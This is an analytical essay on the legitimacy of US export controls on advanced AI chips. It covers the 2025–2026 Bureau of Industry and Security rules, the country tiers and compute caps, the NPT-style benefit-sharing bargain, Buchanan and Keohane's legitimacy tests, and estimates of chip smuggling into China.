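# The legitimacy of denying AI compute to excluded states

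## AI chips, supplier clubs and two senses of legitimacy

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has the most far-reaching controls. American firms design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and factories abroad make them with American machines and software, so the US government can grant, limit or refuse sales even between two other countries. The US controls began in 2022 with China as the main target and have since expanded to cover states that are not US adversaries. Restricted states object that hospitals, banks and public offices use the same processors as armies, so a refusal holds back their economic development as well as their weapons. The dispute is about whether a few suppliers may rightly withhold the chips, and on what terms the states that go without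 could accept this. One much-discussed answer draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for, among other things, a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of making or using one is multiplication and addition. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Operators usually install AI chips by the thousand in data centres, wired together so that they can share one job. The resulting processing capacity is called compute. US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989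 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. To add up different models of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents.

Training creates a model. Software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts its parameters slightly, and repeats this a great many times. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or do a task. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service gives billions of them.

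A government might want to stop others from training the most capable models while leaving them free to use AI for everyday work, but the type of chip does little to separate the two uses. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, judge Nvidia's H200 well suited to both large-scale training and inference. The uses differ in the amount of compute they need. Members of the institute's working group say typical research and commercial jobs need orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. This difference has also blurred somewhat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many developers now use inference-time scaling, in which a model spends more processing on each answer to improve it, so a large stock of chips can increase capability even after training has ended.

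### Why so few can supply them

*U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, lists seven parts of the supply chain besides the chips themselves, from design and specialised chemicals to packaging and testing. Three links in the chain have especially few suppliers.

Engineers need software to design chips with tens of billions of transistors, and most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. A rival would have to match its software to each factory's exact manufacturing process, which these firms and the factories have spent decades doing together. Lithography machines then use light to print the pattern on silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines for the finest patterns. Each one costs well over $100 million and needs mirrors from Germany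 and a light source from California. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips. A new leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers learn to make mostly working chips by producing in volume, but customers place their large orders with the firm that can already do this.

This arrangement works as a policy tool, though nobody designed it as one, because a government that wants to withhold AI chips needs the cooperation of very few others. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own.

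### A chip made in Taiwan and sold to Brazil

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues it. A seller has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Some sales need no licence. For the rest, the seller applies, and the Bureau decides under a review policy that may favour approval, favour denial, or provide only for case-by-case review.

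The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. Suppose a cloud company in São Paulo orders Nvidia chips that TSMC has made in Taiwan and that will never enter the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an AI chip made abroad can fall under American regulations if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant of which a "major component" is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines, so a single essential American tool on the Taiwanese line is enough to meet the second condition.

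The chip's destination must also fall within the rule. For AI chips, the rule used to cover only certain groups of countries, but the latest regulation keeps a worldwide reach, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, so it covers Brazil. A covered sale does not automatically need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required one for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Bureau's reason is that these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the unauthorised transfer of chips to a forbidden user.

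A sale from Taiwan to Brazil therefore now needs a licence from Washington. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, provided the seller files reports. An American cloud firm's data centre in São Paulo can receive chips without a licence, while a Brazilian firm in the same city has to apply for one. The Bureau also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. It gave no particular reason for grouping Brazil with four South-East Asian hubs, as The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained on 17 November, the day after the Bureau issued the rule.

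Brazil is an excluded state in a mild sense. The term covers any state that is refused chips, capped or made to seek a licence under rules it had no part in making, and each condition causes a different grievance. A refused state goes without the chips. A capped state can buy them up to a limit. About 120 countries would have been capped under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide scheme of country tiers that the United States never enforced and has now withdrawn. A state that needs a licence may eventually get everything it asks for, but it has to wait and depends on another government's discretion.

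One country can be in several of these positions at once. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell H200-class chips to China under licence. According to Tang and Tran, total shipments could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The H200s also had to travel from Taiwan through an American testing laboratory so that the United States could collect a 25 percent tariff. The United States still denied China Nvidia's better chips.

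### Supplier clubs and the nuclear bargain

When several states make a sensitive good, a buyer refused by one can turn to another. A supplier club is a group of exporting states that agree on what to withhold and from whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, has 48 member governments and keeps two lists, one of items made specially for nuclear use and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, has since 1996 covered conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Neither is a treaty. Members decide by consensus and apply the lists through their own licensing laws, and under Wassenaar each keeps the final say over its own sales. Of the two clubs, Brazil and China belong only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India belongs only to Wassenaar. The United States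 adopted its controls on AI chips outside both clubs, acting alone at first and seeking partners afterwards.

The NPT, in force since 1970, differs in that the states that accept its limits have signed it. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep that promise, and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI binds every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. Together these articles form the best-known benefit-sharing bargain, an arrangement in which states accept limits on a technology in return for assured access to its peaceful benefits. How far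 the suppliers have honoured Article IV is disputed, but a non-nuclear state can at least cite a commitment they made to it, whereas the firm in São Paulo has no such commitment to cite to the Commerce Department.

### Why a general-purpose technology is a harder case

A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who popularized the term in the 1990s, added that such a technology keeps improving and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. AI is a strong candidate. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the Diffusion Rule, it listed reasoning, coding, and image and speech recognition among the abilities of AI models.

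Denying a state AI chips harms civilians more broadly than denying it the heat shield for a warhead, which deprives it of little besides the warhead. Every industry that would have used the chips loses something, and the state also loses the inventions that would have followed. Most of the people harmed have no part in any threat. The supplier therefore has more to justify than when it withholds a weapon component. It has to show that the danger is grave enough to outweigh a broad civilian loss, that the denial reduces the danger, and that no narrower measure would work as well.

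However, the technology's generality also gives the supplier an argument, because a chip exported for civilian use can also be put to military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its November 2026 rule by arguing that the computing power it covers can train and run models useful for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A limit on the best chips also leaves other computing available. The same rule includes an attempt at a narrower measure. It requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but only where the service exceeds 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, and it exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run. If regulators can set and enforce limits like these, the objection from general use is much weaker. Whether they can is an empirical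 question that the definition of a general-purpose technology cannot settle.

### The right to rule, and belief in it

Calling a control "illegitimate" can mean two things. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is the usual source for the distinction. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, meaning to make rules for others and penalize those who break them. It has sociological legitimacy, or acceptance, if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can have either kind without the other, since people may hate a justified rule or revere an unjustified one.

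Acceptance also differs from compliance. In *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, a comment on the Diffusion Rule for the Berlin institute MERICS, Hmaidi and Chang expected other countries to comply because they would have "no choice but to play by US rules" until somebody else could supply high-end chips. Buchanan and Keohane argue more generally that support based on self-interest or fear may last only as long as the interest or the threat does, whereas moral commitment can sustain an institution when circumstances change. A state that accepts a rule has what they call a content-independent reason to follow it, much as a club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to keep even one he thinks foolish.

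Buchanan and Keohane wrote about multilateral bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, so applying their account to one country's licensing office extends it. A defender of the controls could reject this extension by arguing that a country that declines to sell its own goods isn't governing anyone. That argument is reasonable for a chip made in Arizona, but it is much weaker when the controls cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil and governments that ignore violations can be penalized, because this counts as making rules for others under Buchanan and Keohane's definition.

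Their standard is deliberately lower than justice, because people disagree too much about what justice requires and progress towards it needs working institutions in the meantime. They do not require every state's consent, since that would give tyrannies a veto, but they presume an institution illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. The bare complaint "we never agreed to this" therefore carries more weight from Brazil than from North Korea.

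Beyond consent, they propose three tests. One, minimal moral acceptability, requires that the institution not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. They warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that whoever can supply a good must owe it. A supplier's ability to equip a poor country's hospitals does not by itself show that it has a duty to do so.

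Comparative benefit requires an institution to deliver the good that justifies its existence. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would deliver significantly more of that good and the transition would not be too disruptive. For chip controls, the good is security. They must be compared with other possible controls, such as controls tied to a benefit-sharing bargain, as well as with having no controls.

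Integrity is the match between stated aims and conduct. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme for Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the International Monetary Fund of the 1990s, which relaxed its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons. For chips, the Bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) states two aims, to spread American technology for legitimate commerce and to keep sensitive technology from being turned against national security. A licence granted for a share of the revenue would be hard to reconcile with these aims. The Congressional Research Service reports that in August 2025 the Bureau approved sales of two chips to China on terms that gave the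 US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the three tests it meets and the more fully it meets them, though in a bad enough situation it might fail one and still deserve support. Outsiders often cannot check any of the three, especially when the evidence is secret. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also ask for public reasons and a real chance to contest them, and they suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure of domestic administrative law. The November 2026 rule includes a version of this procedure. The Bureau invited comments from the public, including foreign governments and companies, until 19 January 2027, two months after the licence requirement for Brazil had taken effect.

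## How the United States has sorted countries for chip access since 2025

Since January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security has issued three main rules on who may buy advanced AI chips, and each groups countries differently. Poland would have had a national cap under the first rule and now faces no general licence requirement. Brazil would have had the same cap, but its companies now need a licence. China, which the first rule almost entirely excluded, has been able to apply for H200-class chips since January 2026.

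Before 2025 most countries could buy chips freely. The Bureau's first controls, in October 2022, covered a limited set of destinations. In 2023 it added more and began to require licences for companies headquartered in Country Group D:5, wherever they wanted to install the chips. Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau treats Macau, a Chinese territory that the regulations list separately, in the same way. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has therefore needed a licence since November 2023, while a Malaysian-owned company there did not need one until November 2026.

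### Three tiers, with most of the world in the middle

The first of the three rules was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, and would have required a licence to send advanced chips to buyers in any country. The Bureau would have treated applications mainly according to which of three tiers the buyer's country belonged to.

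The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out the framework's three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners. Twelve of the partners were in Western and Northern Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The bottom tier contained Macau and the 22 countries then in Group D:5. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Brazil, India, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal.

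The Bureau would presume approval for the top tier, meaning that it would grant a licence unless it found a reason not to, and would presume denial for the bottom tier. For the middle tier, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it would presume approval until a country had used up a fixed allocation of compute for 2025 to 2027, and presume denial after that. Ownership counted as well as location. The Bureau would presume approval for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a top-tier country, and denial for one with a parent in Group D:5.

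The Bureau argued that the rule should cover even friendly countries because any export of advanced chips adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with good export controls. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence. The Bureau also wanted the largest clusters of chips, which are suited to frontier training, to be in places where the risk was comparatively low. For the same reason, the rule covered the parameters of the most advanced closed American models, since someone who steals them does not need to train a model.

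In the same document, the Bureau conceded much of what excluded states argue about development. It wrote that the world could not realise the full economic and social benefits of AI unless approved organisations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips, or the models themselves. Its examples included drug production, climate modelling and personal tutors for schoolchildren. The Bureau therefore agreed with countries like Brazil that the chips have civilian value. They disagreed over how many chips a middle-tier country could have before the risk outweighed that value, and the Bureau set a numerical limit where it thought this happened.

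### What the caps came to in chips

The number was 790,000,000 TPP for each middle-tier country. Dividing it by the TPP of an H100, about 15,800, gives

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000.

A country could therefore have imported 50,000 H100s over the three years, or any mix of chips with the same combined TPP. The allocation would have covered fewer chips if they were faster. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000, and a country could have imported only about 22,000 of them.

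According to Perkins Coie, the AI Diffusion Rule let a government double its country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP or 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States certain commitments. This resembled a bargain, but a weak one, because the United States alone set the terms. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to fix allocations beyond the first three years because security needs and the industry were changing. A government that gave the commitments therefore would not have known what allocation they would bring in 2028.

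Every country in the tier had the same allocation, whatever its size. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would have had 34 H100s per million inhabitants, while Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million people, would have had some 36,000 per million. Estonia would hardly have come near its limit, but a large country with an ambitious data-centre programme easily could have. The Bureau might have preferred equal allocations because it feared big clusters, and a cluster of a given size is as dangerous in a small country as in a large one. But equal allocations are hard to defend as a way of sharing out a general-purpose technology.

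The same division converts the other thresholds in the American rules, including the data-centre limit that the Bureau introduced in November 2026.

| Threshold | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 21,900 |
| The same, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 43,900 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Data-centre service to companies from arms-embargoed countries, since November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 760 | 330 |

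### Small orders and approved operators

The Bureau of Industry and Security left two ways past the cap. The first was an exemption for small orders. Under the Bureau's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a seller could ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single buyer without a licence, provided that the buyer was not in Group D:5 or Macau. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes such quantities as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and buyers had to report when they reached the annual limit.

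Orders under the exemption did not count against the national cap. Thirty buyers who each used the exemption in full would have imported slightly more compute in one year than the cap allowed the country in three. But the exemption would not have helped a company that wanted a single large cluster, and splitting one project among thirty nominal buyers is what someone diverting chips would do.

The second way was for the Bureau to validate a data centre's operator in advance. Only companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for universal validation. National validation was open to companies from anywhere except Group D:5 and Macau. Applicants had to satisfy the Bureau about their ownership, staff and supply chain, and about the physical and digital security of the site. One of the benchmarks was FedRAMP High, the strictest general standard for American government cloud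 services.

The Bureau gave the example of a company, ABC, whose licensed chip imports would count against the host country's allocation until it became a national validated operator. It would then receive its own allocation in that country. Chips for universally validated operators would not count against the country's allocation either, so an American cloud company could have filled a data centre in Brazil without using any of Brazil's 50,000. The cap limited the compute that unvalidated companies could own in Brazil, not the total number of chips there. This distinction may matter little to someone who only wants to rent computing time, but it matters a great deal to a government that wants compute under its own control.

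### Abandoned in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

Companies were due to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but they never had to. That month the Bureau, now under Donald Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster write that the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, although many accounts date the repeal to May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's updated alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement later. Both came on 19 November 2026. Until then, the tiers and caps stayed in the regulations, but nobody applied them.

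This caused at least one practical problem. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to another part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. If officials ignored the rule, it was unclear whether they should also ignore the requirement that now depended on it. The Bureau settled the question on 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement, by issuing guidance that the requirement had applied all along, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

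In early 2026 the press also reported on drafts of a new worldwide licensing scheme, again with tiers. The replacement that the Bureau issued in November did not include such a scheme.

### H200s for China

Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau presumed it would deny applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200 exceeds the first with a TPP of 36,000.

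An exporter that meets the conditions gets only a case-by-case review. It must limit shipments to half of what American users have received, send the chips through an American laboratory, and certify that no customer in the United States will wait longer for an order as a result and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The two certifications protect American customers' priority for chips. The Bureau presents them as security measures, reasoning that China's computing capacity should not overtake America's, but they would look much the same if their only purpose were to secure supplies for American companies.

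The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. The Bureau still presumed denial for H200s shipped directly from a factory abroad or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. A Chinese firm could thus have had a better chance of obtaining these chips for Shanghai than for Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

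The limit on volume also differs from the 2025 caps because it grows with American sales. As a hypothetical example, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to customers in the United States, up to 200,000 could have gone to China under licence, though the Bureau may refuse any application. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 200,000 is four times the number the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India before the presumption of denial applied. A rule that permits this is not what one would expect if access followed trust, with allies first and adversaries last.

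### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The third rule is an interim final rule, so it binds immediately while the Bureau collects comments until 19 January 2027. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, several licence exceptions and the control on model parameters. A company in Poland or Kenya can now buy AI chips without a licence, as long as it has no parent company in an arms-embargoed country and does not serve companies from those countries on a large scale.

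Two groups of countries whose buyers need a licence have replaced the tiers. The first consists of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the American lists of countries of concern for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. The Bureau restored the requirements that had applied to them before 2025. The missile technology list has included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so this group includes wealthy partners as well as adversaries. The second group is new and consists of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

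Another control depends on whom a data centre serves, wherever it is located. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Johor. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Group D:5 or Macau.

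Data centres that are networked to share work as a single system count as one towards the limit. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s at a site in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore. Each half comes to 6,320,000 TPP, well within the limit, but if the operator has networked the two sites in this way, the total of 12,640,000 TPP is over it. The control also applies to chips already installed. An operator that bought its processors for local customers and later takes on Chinese ones needs a licence when it crosses the limit, even if it had no part in the original export.

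Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable", understandably, since for seventeen years the operators had an official opinion that renting out computing power was not an export.

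The last part of the rule concerns countries that might try to avoid the controls by designing their own chips. A company can design an AI chip and pay a factory such as TSMC to make it. The factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, a group that now includes Singapore and Brazil.

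### Why these five countries

In the summary of the rule, the Bureau cites a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, but in the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable". Many countries could pose an above-normal risk without posing an unacceptable one, and a government could not tell from either phrase what it would have to change to leave the list. The background section gives no figures for diversion and no country-by-country reasons.

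Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), published the same week, links the rule to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and may have gone on to other countries. Malaysia opened its own inquiry and said it would not let itself be used to get round export controls. This is a real reason to look harder at Singapore and Malaysia, though so far there are only investigations, not findings. It gives much less reason to include Indonesia and Thailand, beyond the fact that they are in the same region and have their own data centres.

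Brazil is far from that trade. According to The Brazilian Report, the most likely explanation for the country's licence requirement is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, planned for TikTok, the video service founded by the Chinese company ByteDance. If that is right, it would explain how the two controls fit together. The limit on data-centre service exempts commercial recommender systems, including those that choose the next video, so a TikTok site might escape that control but would still be covered by a countrywide licence requirement. However, every Brazilian hospital or bank that buys its own advanced chips would then have to apply for a licence because of one project, when the Bureau could have named that project instead.

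### An exemption that depends on the parent company

Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company need no licence in any of the five countries. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) pointed out that this could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand, while other operators face tighter controls and perhaps higher costs.

The exemption spares American companies the application, the wait and the risk of refusal, but they must still observe the limit on service to Chinese customers, which applies everywhere. A reasonable security argument for this is that American authorities can question the directors of an American parent company, demand its records and prosecute it, while they have much less power over a company in Jakarta.

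However, the argument would justify exempting other companies too. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Japanese or German operator could apply for universal validation on the same terms as an American one, and a Thai operator could still earn national validation by meeting the security standard. In November 2026 the Bureau removed both routes from the regulations and made the exemption depend on the nationality of a company's parent. A Japanese company building in Bangkok now needs to apply for a licence just as a Thai one does, and neither can qualify for the exemption by guarding its chips better. If the concern is diversion, a security test would seem to address it more directly than a nationality test. The exemption also means that identical chips shipped to the same street in Bangkok may or may not need a US licence, depending on who owns the company occupying the building.

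### Who decided, and who can appeal

The Bureau says it spent a year consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts on the AI Diffusion Rule. The public, including foreign governments, could comment until 15 May 2025, the day compliance was due to begin. The middle-tier countries thus learned of their caps after the Bureau had set them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its press release that the November 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations. The Associated Press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department, to which the Bureau belongs, of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and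 suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. On the day the rule came out, Trump left for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Although these events don't show that the diversion risk is invented, they make it difficult for an outsider to tell how much the timing of a restriction owes to that risk and how much to diplomacy or rivalry between departments.

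Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Bureau to issue rules without advance notice, public comment or a delay before they take effect. The Bureau relied on this section when it issued the H200 rule as final with no comment period. The section also exempts the Bureau's decisions from the ordinary court review of federal agencies. A company that is refused a licence may appeal within the Commerce Department to the under secretary who runs the Bureau, whose decision is final.

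That appeal lets applicants challenge individual decisions. A government that believes the Bureau has put its country on the wrong list can't use it to challenge the listing, but it can file a public comment or negotiate. Only the Secretary of Commerce can add a sixth country to the five, and must first consult either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

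## The security and safety cases for withholding chips

Defenders of the American export controls make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The strategic argument is that AI will decide which states are powerful, so the United States should keep its rivals, above all China, well behind. The safety argument is that some AI systems could kill enormous numbers of people, through misuse or because their developers lose control of them, so only a few well-supervised organisations should be able to build them. Either argument can lead a government to refuse an export, but they have very different implications for a bank in São Paulo or a careless laboratory in California.

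### The strategic case

In full, the strategic argument has four premises:

1. AI will largely determine military and economic power.
2. The United States and its allies are safer the further they are ahead of their rivals.
3. Chips are the input to AI that a government can most easily withhold.
4. Chips reach rivals through other countries, so the controls have to cover those countries too.

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, set out much of this case in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech he gave less than a month before the first controls on AI chips for China. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", technologies that increase what a country can do in many other fields. The Bureau of Industry and Security was more specific about military uses, concluding in 2022 that the armed forces it was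 worried about would use AI to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan logistics, and run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's stock of chips becomes something like the size of its workforce. Countries with more chips could then outcompete the rest. This strengthens the case for a lead in chips. But if chips come to matter as much as workers do now, withholding them would also do much more harm to the excluded countries.

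Sullivan announced that the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, because so many other technologies depend on them. It had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, which let rivals buy better products as American ones improved. Under a fixed export limit, the gap between the chips that American and restricted buyers can have grows with each generation, even if regulators do nothing. The Bureau's main control covers AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H100 has 3.3 times that TPP, and a B200 has 7.5 times.

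American policy has since moved partway back. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register permits H200 sales that would still leave China behind, but not as far behind as possible. This is closer to the old sliding scale than to the approach in Sullivan's speech.

A defender of withholding chips also has to explain why China should not have them for its hospitals. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan argues that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs flow directly to its security establishment. If he is right, a Chinese buyer's promise of civilian use offers little assurance. But this argument is specific to China's political system and gives no reason to refuse chips to a hospital in Brazil or Thailand. The strategic case applies to those countries only because chips might leak from them.

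Chips are easier to withhold than the other things AI needs. Researchers move between countries and publish their methods, and a thief can quickly copy a model's parameters to anywhere in the world. Chips have to be made and shipped, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, which is good reason to think that a shortage of chips holds back the best models. But the number of chips needed for a particular dangerous ability can fall as training methods improve, and Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a future in which AI development needs less compute.

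Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that denial works. The United States and its partners had restricted technology exports to Russia earlier in 2022, and he said this had left the country using chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be used to harm adversaries and gradually weaken their forces, as well as to prevent a danger. But Russia had invaded a neighbour, so the harm was partly a penalty for the invasion. Harming a country that has done nothing of the kind is much harder to justify.

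### How many chips reach China anyway

The most detailed public estimate of how much compute leaks into China through other countries is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It puts the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China.

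Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways, using diversions from the lawful supply chain and sales by dealers in China. For the first estimate, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the probable number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first because indictments often contain specific quantities.

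The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and the authorities detect between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a middle value of 25 percent. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are reasonable comparisons but don't measure chip smuggling.

Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither has been proved in court. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but the count doesn't show where they went.

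Other estimates are similar. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates corroborate each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

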